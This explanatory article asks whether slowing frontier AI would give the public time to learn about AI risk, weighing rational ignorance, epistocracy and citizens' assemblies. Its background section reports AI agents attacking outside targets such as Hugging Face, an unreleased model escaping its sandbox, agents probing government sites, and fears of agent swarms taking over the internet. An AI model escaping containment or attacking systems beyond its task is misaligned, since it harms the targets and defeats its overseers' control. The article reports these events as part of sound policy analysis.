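# Would more time produce informed public opinion on AI risk? Rational ignorance, epistocracy and the replies

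## The claim that a slowdown would let the public learn, and the objections to it

Many people who want companies to develop advanced artificial intelligence more slowly argue for it on democratic grounds. They say that the technology may bring severe risks that most people know little about, and that extra time would let the public learn about them and then take part in deciding what to do. Economists and political philosophers have argued for decades over the assumptions behind that reasoning, mostly without AI in mind. They disagree about whether voters have any reason to study public questions, whether study would improve their opinions, and whether government should depend on those opinions at all. The dispute took on practical importance in September 2026, when the leaders of four of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on the same day.

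### Frontier AI and technical risk

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The companies that do this work, often called frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their newest systems can act as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. These systems also help build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

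*Technical AI risk* is large-scale harm whose likelihood depends on technical facts about AI systems. One kind is misuse, such as using a system to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where a system pursues goals that nobody gave it and people cannot stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He says that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei also lists economic disruption as a danger, but voters can judge much of that from experience, whereas hardly anyone has experience of looking inside a model.

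### What a slowdown could consist of

A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. The extreme case is a full pause. Governments could instead cap the computing power that goes into AI research, forbid the training or release of models above some level of capability until safety measures catch up, or make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. A single company can also postpone a training run on its own.

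These measures would gain very different amounts of time. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated some of the delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. On the median estimate, requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these medians are highly uncertain. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a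 deal with China, and would pause AI research and development now to seek one.

### The calls of 12 September 2026 and what followed

Pressure had built up over the summer. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Meanwhile, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, after which the episode is named. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. In early September, an Anthropic researcher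 resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday 12 September, gave the idea its current name. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack turned out to be harmless but could have been catastrophic with more capable agents, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan would not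 halt progress, which Amodei said would still seem fast.

The replies came within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

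Others were unconvinced. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, stressed that China would catch up, and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, saw the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

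The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight as the checks. Trump called it "morally binding". That same day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might fail even to introduce a joint bill before the November election. OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Getting all the developers to agree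 proved harder. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how difficult a joint approach would be.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks much smaller beside Lifland's estimate of two or three days. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. That comparison covers a whole year, so it cannot show what the September calls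 changed.

By 4 December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but it had three serious bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One, a draft named the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal body require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. A White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Individual companies had delayed particular models, but no law or agreement yet slowed frontier development as a whole.

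### The argument for learning

Amodei wants the extra time mainly for safety research. In the September essay, he adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would bring "more time for the necessary public deliberations". This argument depends on four premises.

1. A slowdown gives time. The most dangerous systems, and the decisions about them, arrive later than they otherwise would.
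2. Time lets people learn. Members of the public use a good part of it to find out about technical AI risk.
3. Learning improves opinion. People who know more hold views that better fit the facts and their own values.
4. Better opinion improves decisions, or makes them more legitimate.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Even if the argument failed, that would not settle whether to slow down, because the case for a slowdown based on safety research does not depend on voters learning anything.

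The length of a slowdown is less certain than supporters sometimes assume. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. Without a deal that includes China, the public could count on a year at most, and the proposed waiting period would provide only about two months. Legislation is slower than either. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for instance, would take effect only after 18 months.

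The public also would not spend the whole of a slowdown learning about AI risk. People tend to learn about an issue while it has *salience*, meaning that they rate it as important compared with other issues. The economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage *issue-attention cycle*, in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades, often while the problem remains. If a slowdown outlasted public interest, people would learn little in the remaining time.

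Researchers study part of the question of whether learning improves opinion by estimating a population's *enlightened preferences*. These are the opinions the population would hold if each person were as well informed as the best-informed people of similar background. A large gap between these and actual opinions suggests that knowledge would change minds, but it takes a further argument to show that it would change them for the better.

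### Three objections

*Rational ignorance* means not learning about politics because one vote almost never decides anything and learning takes time. On this view, a voter who skips the literature on AI safety is behaving sensibly, and a slowdown changes neither the odds that their vote is decisive nor the hours the reading would take. This is an objection to premise 2, that time lets people learn.

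The economist Bryan Caplan has a harsher version, *rational irrationality*, in which people keep pleasing false beliefs because being wrong does them almost no harm. If he is right, someone who enjoys believing that AI will save everyone, or doom everyone, may spend a long pause collecting support for that belief rather than testing it. This puts premise 3 in doubt as well.

*Unknowledgeability* is the claim that neither voters nor experts can reliably know how a policy will affect a complex society. A citizen might learn everything researchers know about training AI models and still be unable to predict how a cap on computing power would affect safety, the economy or China's behaviour. This is an objection to premise 3, because people could learn a great deal without their opinions on policy becoming more reliable.

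*Epistocracy* distributes political power at least partly by knowledge or competence. Its defenders can accept that a slowdown would teach the public something, but argue that people who already know more would still make better decisions. They dispute premise 4, the step from better public opinion to better or more legitimate decisions.

Rational ignorance and epistocracy are compatible, since rational ignorance explains why most people know little and epistocracy proposes what to do about it. Unknowledgeability fits badly with epistocracy, because if experts can't foresee a policy's effects either, their knowledge is a poor reason to give them more power. A critic of the learning argument who wants to combine these two objections has to explain which matters experts can know about.

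### Ways around mass learning

Suppose that rational ignorance is right and most people never study the subject. Defenders of the public's role then have three substitutes to propose.

*Cues* require the least effort from people. A cue is a signal, such as an endorsement by a party, a group or an expert, that lets a person reach a view without studying the matter. The September statements could serve as one. Often the cue comes from a *trusted intermediary*, a person or body that studies a question for others, who then adopt its conclusion. This works only if people pick intermediaries who deserve their trust.

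Lay juries require a lot of work from a few ordinary people, who listen to witnesses, including opposing experts, and return a verdict on a defined question. Each juror is one of perhaps a dozen, and so has much less excuse for not paying attention than one voter among millions.

A *minipublic* is similar to a jury but larger. Organisers choose citizens by lot so that the group is broadly representative, and its members hear evidence, discuss it and report. Two kinds are citizens' assemblies, which usually end in recommendations, and deliberative polls, in which organisers survey members' opinions before and after the discussion. Either kind could inform its members thoroughly without changing what anyone else thinks, unless other people treat the result as a cue for their own opinions.

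### Better decisions and more legitimate ones

Supporters of a slowdown often conflate the two alternatives in Premise 4, a better decision or a more legitimate one. A decision is better if it leads to better results, such as fewer catastrophes or more of the benefits. It is more legitimate if the people who must live with it have good reason to accept that whoever made it had the right to, even if they think it mistaken. If a committee of engineers and an informed electorate would choose exactly the same speed limit for AI, the results would be identical whichever group decided, but many people would still feel that only the electorate was entitled to choose.

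The reaction to Amodei's essay contained both kinds of complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is probably sincere but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Much of the case concerns results. Karpf expects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic and a fraction of its salaries would end up applying for jobs there, much as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen grew too close to Enron, whose books it audited. But the question of who should pace the frontier would remain even if self-regulation worked perfectly, because nobody elected the heads of these companies.

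The objections therefore don't apply equally to the two proposed benefits of a slowdown, better decisions and legitimacy. Unknowledgeability, if true, undermines the hope of better decisions but largely doesn't affect legitimacy. It may even strengthen the public's claim to decide, since no expert could then say that ordinary people were overruling superior knowledge. The effect of rational ignorance on legitimacy depends on where legitimacy comes from. If an equal say is enough, uninformed voters can still confer it, and they need a slowdown to give them time to vote rather than time to study. If consent has to be informed, their ignorance weakens this benefit too. Epistocracy challenges both benefits, because its defenders deny that people have a right to an equal share of power when they would use it badly.

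## Deciding what the public would need to know

People who ask for an informed public rarely say how informed it should be, and the strength of the objections to public learning depends on the answer. If voters must understand how engineers search a model for hidden goals, almost nobody will qualify, even after a ten-year slowdown. If they only need to know which organisations report such work honestly, many people could learn a good deal in an evening. Even if the public never learns the engineering, it may still be able to learn whom to believe.

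### Three standards

The most demanding standard is knowing the technical facts. Ter-Minassian (2025) comes close to this standard in *Democratizing AI Governance*, arguing that effective governance requires understanding how developers train AI systems, how robust the systems are and how far anyone can explain their outputs, as well as being aware of their social effects. This need not mean that every voter needs this knowledge. To show that outsiders can acquire it, Ter-Minassian cites courses for policymakers, whose job gives them a reason to attend.

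In practice, the standard mostly helps people who want experts to decide. Ter-Minassian also sets out their argument, drawing on the French physicist Étienne Klein. They argue that because scientific truth comes from testing rather than agreement, some voices must count for more than others. But applied strictly, the standard would also disqualify many specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

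The political philosopher Thomas Christiano asks much less of citizens. Under his division of labour, they choose society's aims and experts work out the means. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) quotes him as saying that this keeps citizens "in the driver's seat", and that the aims include "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". A non-instrumental value is something worth having for its own sake. Citizens mostly choose aims by picking among packages that parties and associations put together, and they later judge whether policy served those aims. The rationale, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on democracy that Christiano co-wrote, is that everyday life teaches people a lot about their own values and interests but very little about drafting policy.

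Citizens then need some way to keep experts honest. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) lists four safeguards in Christiano's account. People can trust experts who share their outlook (solidarity). Rival experts point out evidence their opponents ignore (competition), and experts who fail or deceive lose their reputations or posts (sanctions). The fourth safeguard, overlapping understanding, is a chain of people who each understand part of what the previous one knows. For example, an AI researcher might explain a test of a dangerous capability to a Senate staffer. The staffer could then explain the test's implications to a senator or a journalist, who could explain them to voters.

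Judging results is the weak point, because it takes some knowledge of what works. It is even harder when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% under one set of rules and 0.1% under a stricter set. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time under the laxer rules and 99% of the time under the stricter ones, so a citizen who looked only at the record could hardly tell which rules were safer.

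That citizen would have to rely on someone who had looked at more than the record. This leads to the least demanding standard, which is knowing enough to pick a reliable source. The encyclopedia defends it with work by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins on the mental shortcuts people use throughout economic and political life. A book chapter, *The Division of Democratic Labor*, argues that citizens can rely on credentialed experts for the factual beliefs behind their judgments of justice. Prijić-Samaržija wants citizens to base this trust on evidence about the experts' character, their institution's reputation, or the conditions that discourage lying and incompetence. Without knowing any machine learning, they might ask who pays an AI evaluator, whether it can publish without the developer's permission, and whether its past warnings proved right.

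A person can combine the two less demanding standards by choosing their own aims and relying on a source for the facts. This is the most plausible target for a slowdown meant to inform the public. Researchers who estimate enlightened preferences must also decide what counts as well informed.

### Should the largest training runs need a licence?

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Under a licensing rule, a developer would need a regulator's permission before starting a run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Governments have already imposed lighter duties on developers who exceed such amounts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two examples. Above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, developers must test their models and report serious incidents. Above the American threshold, which was 10²⁶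 operations as of 2024, they had to notify the government.

Someone who answers yes or no to a licence is answering at least five questions at once.

| Question | Kind | Does it need expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the computing power used in training show how dangerous a model is? | Technical fact | Yes |
| How far would a licence reduce the chance of catastrophe, and what would it delay? | Forecast | Yes, if anyone can answer it |
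| What chance of catastrophe is worth running for the benefits? | Acceptable risk | No |
| Who should bear the costs and the danger? | Fair distribution | No, but it needs facts about who gains and loses |
| Would the regulator use its power honestly and competently? | Trust | Some, mostly about institutions rather than AI |

Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than a model's capabilities are. Because regulators can measure it easily, Koessler and colleagues would still use it, but only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that computing power alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. A voter who didn't know this might support a licensing rule that let a small but dangerous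 model through.

The forecast is harder because there have been few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend on modelling and expert judgment. Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation, in which one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Lifland's estimates of delay are forecasts of this kind.

Acceptable risk is different, because people can say how much risk they would accept without estimating the actual risk. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which the questions supplied the probabilities. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Respondents don't have to live through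 a delay they accept in a survey, so these answers may overstate people's patience, but a course in machine learning would not obviously correct them.

Engineering also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because engineers in two countries could agree on every fact about an accident and still be bound by national standards to reach opposite verdicts. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly chance regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A yearly chance of one in ten million would be acceptable under a British standard for transporting dangerous substances but unacceptable under a Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations.

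Fair distribution is a problem because a licence also affects people who don't vote on it. A delay could deprive patients of a treatment, while an accident could harm people in countries with no say in the rule. On trust, the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (average −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). Voters can assess much of this without technical knowledge of AI. Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators, for instance, concern careers and salaries.

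Voters who choose their own aims still depend on experts' estimates to decide which policy serves them. Suppose experts agree that unlicensed training carries a 2% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and that a licence would cut this to 1%. Someone who tolerates a 5% risk doesn't need the licence. Someone who tolerates 1% should support it, and someone who tolerates only 0.1% should want something much stricter, perhaps a pause. These three people disagree about policy even though they agree on the facts. Now suppose the experts revise their estimates to 0.2% without a licence and 0.1% with one. The person who tolerates 1% no longer needs the licence, and the person who tolerates 0.1% should now be satisfied with it. Real voters would also weigh the downsides of each policy.

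### What "a one per cent chance of catastrophe" leaves open

The table makes the division look clearer than it is. Before experts could apply a public limit such as "no more than a one per cent chance of catastrophe", they would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody added safeguards. The paper defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Many people would tolerate a much higher chance of losing the money than of losing the lives. The researchers also warned, in an account by MIT Sloan, that the risk categories overlap, so adding up the figures would not give a total.

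The one per cent figure also needs a unit and a baseline. If it applies to each model, and the risks are independent, 20 models together carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Noetel reports that 94% of the Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but aviation's risk is usually stated per flight or per hour of flying, and AI has no obvious equivalent. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now measure only the risk that their model adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. The total risk can therefore keep rising even if each model adds very little.

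Even the statement that the evidence is too weak to act on contains a value judgment, because how much evidence to demand should depend partly on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and on courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. One objection is that a terrible enough story could then block anything, however improbable the story is. Price grants this in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

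Experts can therefore settle questions of value without anyone noticing, including themselves. Ivanković raises the related problem for Christiano that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, which is known as a framing effect. A briefing that gives a licence "a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe" may win more support than one that gives it "a 1% chance of catastrophe". Experts may also weigh risk differently from the people they advise. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that perceived risk had a significantly weaker influence on experts' overall view of AI than on the public's. Professional interests may also affect experts' answers to questions that look technical. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, private-sector experts leaned slightly against using computing power to pick out systems for scrutiny, while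 other experts leaned towards it.

At present, companies make many of these choices. Most set limits on what a model can do before they add safeguards, rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm, so they don't state how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it had arrived at its risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what was acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI technologists have taken over decisions that call for democratic deliberation. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr went somewhat beyond that role himself when he recommended an upper limit for nuclear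 power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of routine living, though others would still decide whether to adopt it.

This makes Christiano's division of labour more demanding, though not useless. Experts would have to publish separate estimates for different harms, periods and baselines, so that they didn't decide for the public by how they defined the risk. Citizens would have to know what an estimate covers before judging whether the risk is acceptable, which takes more than having values but far less knowledge than training a model.

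### Which decisions to give to citizens

The public doesn't have to settle every value question about AI. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley thinks citizens have a strong claim to decide about huge risks that others impose on them, but he objects to a majority banning chatbots merely because it dislikes them. Whether to require a licence for the largest training runs is a question about imposed risk, so the public has a strong claim to decide it.

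In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes a similar boundary for citizens' assemblies. An assembly should decide what society values and how much risk it will bear, and should later review whether institutions acted legitimately. It should not diagnose technical incidents, which call for speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and officials act within them. An assembly could have decided whether a sandbox escape should stop training before OpenAI's unreleased model escaped, though engineers would still have had to work out how it did so. The later review would be harder to separate from the diagnosis, because citizens can't judge a response without a reliable account of what happened. If the company under review supplied that account,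 citizens would again have to decide whom to trust.

Citizens may also be able to do more than choose aims. Ter-Minassian describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people chosen by lot. The convention started with its main aim already set, which was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Its members had to find the means, almost the reverse of Christiano's arrangement, and they produced 149 proposals. They had months and a lot of expert help, and some felt that the experts were steering them. The government later weakened several of the main proposals, so the convention is better evidence that citizens can work on policy than that their policies would succeed.

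Ter-Minassian recommends stronger expert oversight of AI at first and more public input as understanding grows. That order suits a technology whose important decisions come late. With frontier AI, it could leave the public little to decide, because the early decisions include what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk companies may take.

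## Working out whether a voter has reason to learn

A person might need an evening to choose their own aims and find a reliable source for the facts. The theory of rational ignorance holds that most people have no good reason to spend an evening that way. The theory rests on a calculation with four terms, and extra time could help only by changing at least one of them.

### Downs's calculation

Anthony Downs, who later described the issue-attention cycle, set out the argument in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). Downs assumes that people vote for whichever party would benefit them most, and that they seek information only when its expected return exceeds its expected cost. Information that costs no money still takes time to absorb. The return is the difference between getting the right party and getting the wrong one, but a voter's studying produces that return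 only if their single vote decides the election. Otherwise the same party wins whatever they have learned. So learning pays only if:

chance of being decisive × chance that learning corrects the vote × gain from the better outcome > cost of learning

The second term is a net figure, because study can also turn a right vote into a wrong one.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, as of a week before it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need its electoral votes by the chance that its popular vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the four states where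 a vote was most likely to matter.

We have to invent the remaining numbers. Suppose that one candidate's AI policy would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and that a life is worth $10 million. The better outcome is then worth $10,000 to each person, and a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth about $0.0002. If an evening's reading has a 5% chance of switching someone's vote to the better candidate, the reading is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to them. If they value their time at $30 an hour, that justifies about a thousandth of a second of reading.

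Downs therefore called political ignorance "a highly rational response to the facts of political life" in a large democracy. Exceptions include people who enjoy being well informed, expect a very close election, or need the information to persuade other voters or lobby the government. An AI company's lobbyist, for example, has good reason to read a bill that a voter would gain little from reading.

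Downs also explains why people can want an informed electorate without becoming informed themselves. If most voters are well informed, the government has to serve them, and uninformed people with similar interests benefit too. If most voters are ignorant, one person's study won't change that. Either way, a selfish person does best by not studying.

### Voters who care about other people

The result changes if voters count other people's gains as well as their own. A benefit of $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans comes to $3.4 trillion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that is worth about $57,000.

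| Voter | Value of voting correctly | Value of study with a 5% chance of correcting the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, average chance of deciding | $0.0002 | $0.000008 |
| Selfish, one of the closest states | $0.001 | $0.00005 |
| Counts everyone equally, average chance | $57,000 | $2,800 |
| Counts everyone equally, one of the closest states | $340,000 | $17,000 |

A three-hour evening costs $90 at $30 an hour, so the unselfish voter should spend it reading.

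Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan use this kind of reasoning to argue that voting can be rational even in a huge electorate. As the electorate grows, the chance of being decisive shrinks, but the number of people who would benefit grows, and the two roughly cancel out. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, passes on a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance can't be much lower than one in the number of voters, provided the election has a single count and isn't a foregone conclusion. The proof assumes only that the probabilities of different vote shares have a single peak. The reasoning extends to learning, because an unselfish voter who guesses is as likely to decide the election wrongly as rightly.

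The $2,800 figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Candidates don't always carry out their policies. If electing the better one raised the chance of the safer policy by only 10 percentage points, the evening would be worth $280. If the voter also valued a stranger's dollar only a tenth as much as their own, it would be worth about $28, and they would have little reason to spend the evening learning. If both parties have similar AI policies, the gain is close to zero for selfish and unselfish voters alike.

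The reply also holds only if study improves votes. If unknowledgeability is right and nobody can tell which policy would reduce the risk, learning has no chance of correcting a vote, so an evening of study has no value. Caring about other people therefore gives a voter reason to learn only if there is something reliable to learn.

### Beliefs that cost the believer nothing

Downs's voters would accept correct information if it were free, but the voters in Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* would often turn it down. Caplan treats a pleasing false belief like any other good, which people consume more of when it costs them less money. A shopper who is wrong about which fruit is ripe goes home with bad fruit and soon learns better, whereas a voter who is wrong about AI gets the same policy as everybody else. In the example above, backing the wrong candidate costs a selfish voter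 an expected $0.0002, so a false belief is worth keeping if the comfort or pride it brings is worth more than that.

By 2026 this argument was being used in the debate about AI risk to answer people who doubt that anyone would let a real danger go unaddressed. One person's opinion about AI has almost no effect on the danger, so what most people believe will depend on other things, such as whether the belief is reassuring, fits their existing politics, or makes them sound clever rather than unhinged. Even weak motives are enough to shape these beliefs. Someone with shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has a small reason to think the risk is low. An employee at an AI lab whose work adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk may find it convenient to treat that as zero. Only a few people, such as the heads of labs and senior politicians, make decisions big enough for their own mistakes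 to affect them much.

The argument applies to alarming beliefs as well as comforting ones, so it can't show which side is wrong about AI. It also implies that making information easier to get will help less than Downs's theory suggests, because although people who are merely ignorant should then change their minds, people who enjoy their errors may not.

### Friedman's objection

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thinks this approach gets voters wrong, because most of them don't know how little one vote matters. *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, his reply in Cato Unbound to the legal scholar Ilya Somin, cites survey evidence that 70% of American voters think their individual votes "really matter". In another survey, 89% said that influencing government policy was a very or somewhat important reason they had voted. In each of Friedman's political science classes, at most one or two students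 had heard that a vote might not be decisive. Voters who have never considered how unlikely their vote is to decide an election can't be staying ignorant for that reason.

Somin defends his view by arguing that voting takes little effort and learning takes a lot, so someone who overrates their influence may still find it worth voting but not worth studying first. Friedman answers that this person would need an estimate of how much better one candidate is, and anyone who has such an estimate must think they already know enough. Many voters do think this. In a Pew poll taken four months before the 2012 election, 90% of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69% said the same about Mitt Romney.

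Friedman argues that the complexity of society is an "unknown unknown" for most voters, who think society is simple and don't suspect that they are missing anything. But nobody can estimate the second term of the calculation, the chance that learning will correct their vote, without some idea of what they would learn. Downs accepts that people rarely know the return on information in advance and has them use the expected return instead, but people can't form a sensible expectation about facts whose existence they don't suspect. This objection is most damaging to the hopeful case of the unselfish voter. Someone who feels sure that AI is only a better search engine will put the chance of correction at zero, and multiplying $57,000 by zero gives learning no expected value.

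A defender of Downs or Caplan can give up the claim that voters calculate. Shoppers get better at choosing fruit without calculating anything, because they notice when they have bought bad fruit. A careless voter gets no such feedback, so careless habits survive. This is a fair answer. The 70% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since some people who say that their vote matters may mean only that it is worth casting. Still, Friedman is probably right that few people decide to be ignorant. The arithmetic still holds as an account of what a selfish voter would gain by studying, which is almost nothing whether or not the voter knows it.

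The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Downs is right, learning needs to take less time and effort. If Friedman is right, people first need to find out that they have missed something. They wouldn't find that out in a quiet year, but they might after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

### Which terms could more time change?

A slowdown wouldn't change the chance that one vote will decide an election, which depends on the number of voters and the closeness of the race. In the United States, a short slowdown might not include a national vote. A one-year slowdown starting in December 2026 would end almost a year before the next federal general election, in November 2028. Whatever people learned would have to last until then or reach politicians in another way, such as through letters and opinion polls.

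The gain from the better outcome could rise if the parties used the time to adopt clearly different policies on AI, and the chance that learning corrects the vote could rise if researchers produced better evidence. More time alone would not guarantee either change.

The cost of learning is the part of this calculation most likely to change. An hour will be as valuable next year as it is now, but people might need fewer hours if journalists and researchers had time to write good explanations. Saving those hours makes no practical difference to a selfish voter, because even a ten-minute summary takes $5 worth of their time and returns less than a thousandth of a cent. It matters more to people who are curious or care about others.

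Voters can also learn about politics without spending extra time on it. Downs described a stream of "free" information that reaches everyone through conversations with colleagues, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio, which are all things people would spend time on anyway. A slowdown that kept AI in the news could add more information about AI to this stream.

### Learning about AI by using it

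People learn about AI without extra effort when they use it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. An accountant whose AI agent invents a figure or ignores an instruction learns something about the technology during paid working hours. But this experience teaches people how reliable today's products are, and months of good service from a chatbot are weak evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

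Chatbots could also teach people about AI policy in passing, but politics seldom comes up. Free Systems found that it accounted for about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. The share rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May, so people ask more about politics when a vote is near. Most political use is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' messages on political matters.

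An experiment on covert persuasion gives an idea of how much people absorb from passing remarks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers chose the subject partly because it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, and 40% still never saw a mention.

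The remarks moved the group's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved people's views by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Users whose habits exposed them to more of the remarks were no more persuaded than the rest. The experiment measured opinions rather than knowledge, but remarks too brief to persuade people probably don't teach them much either, so most learning from chatbots will have to come from people who set out to learn.

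### Asking a chatbot on purpose

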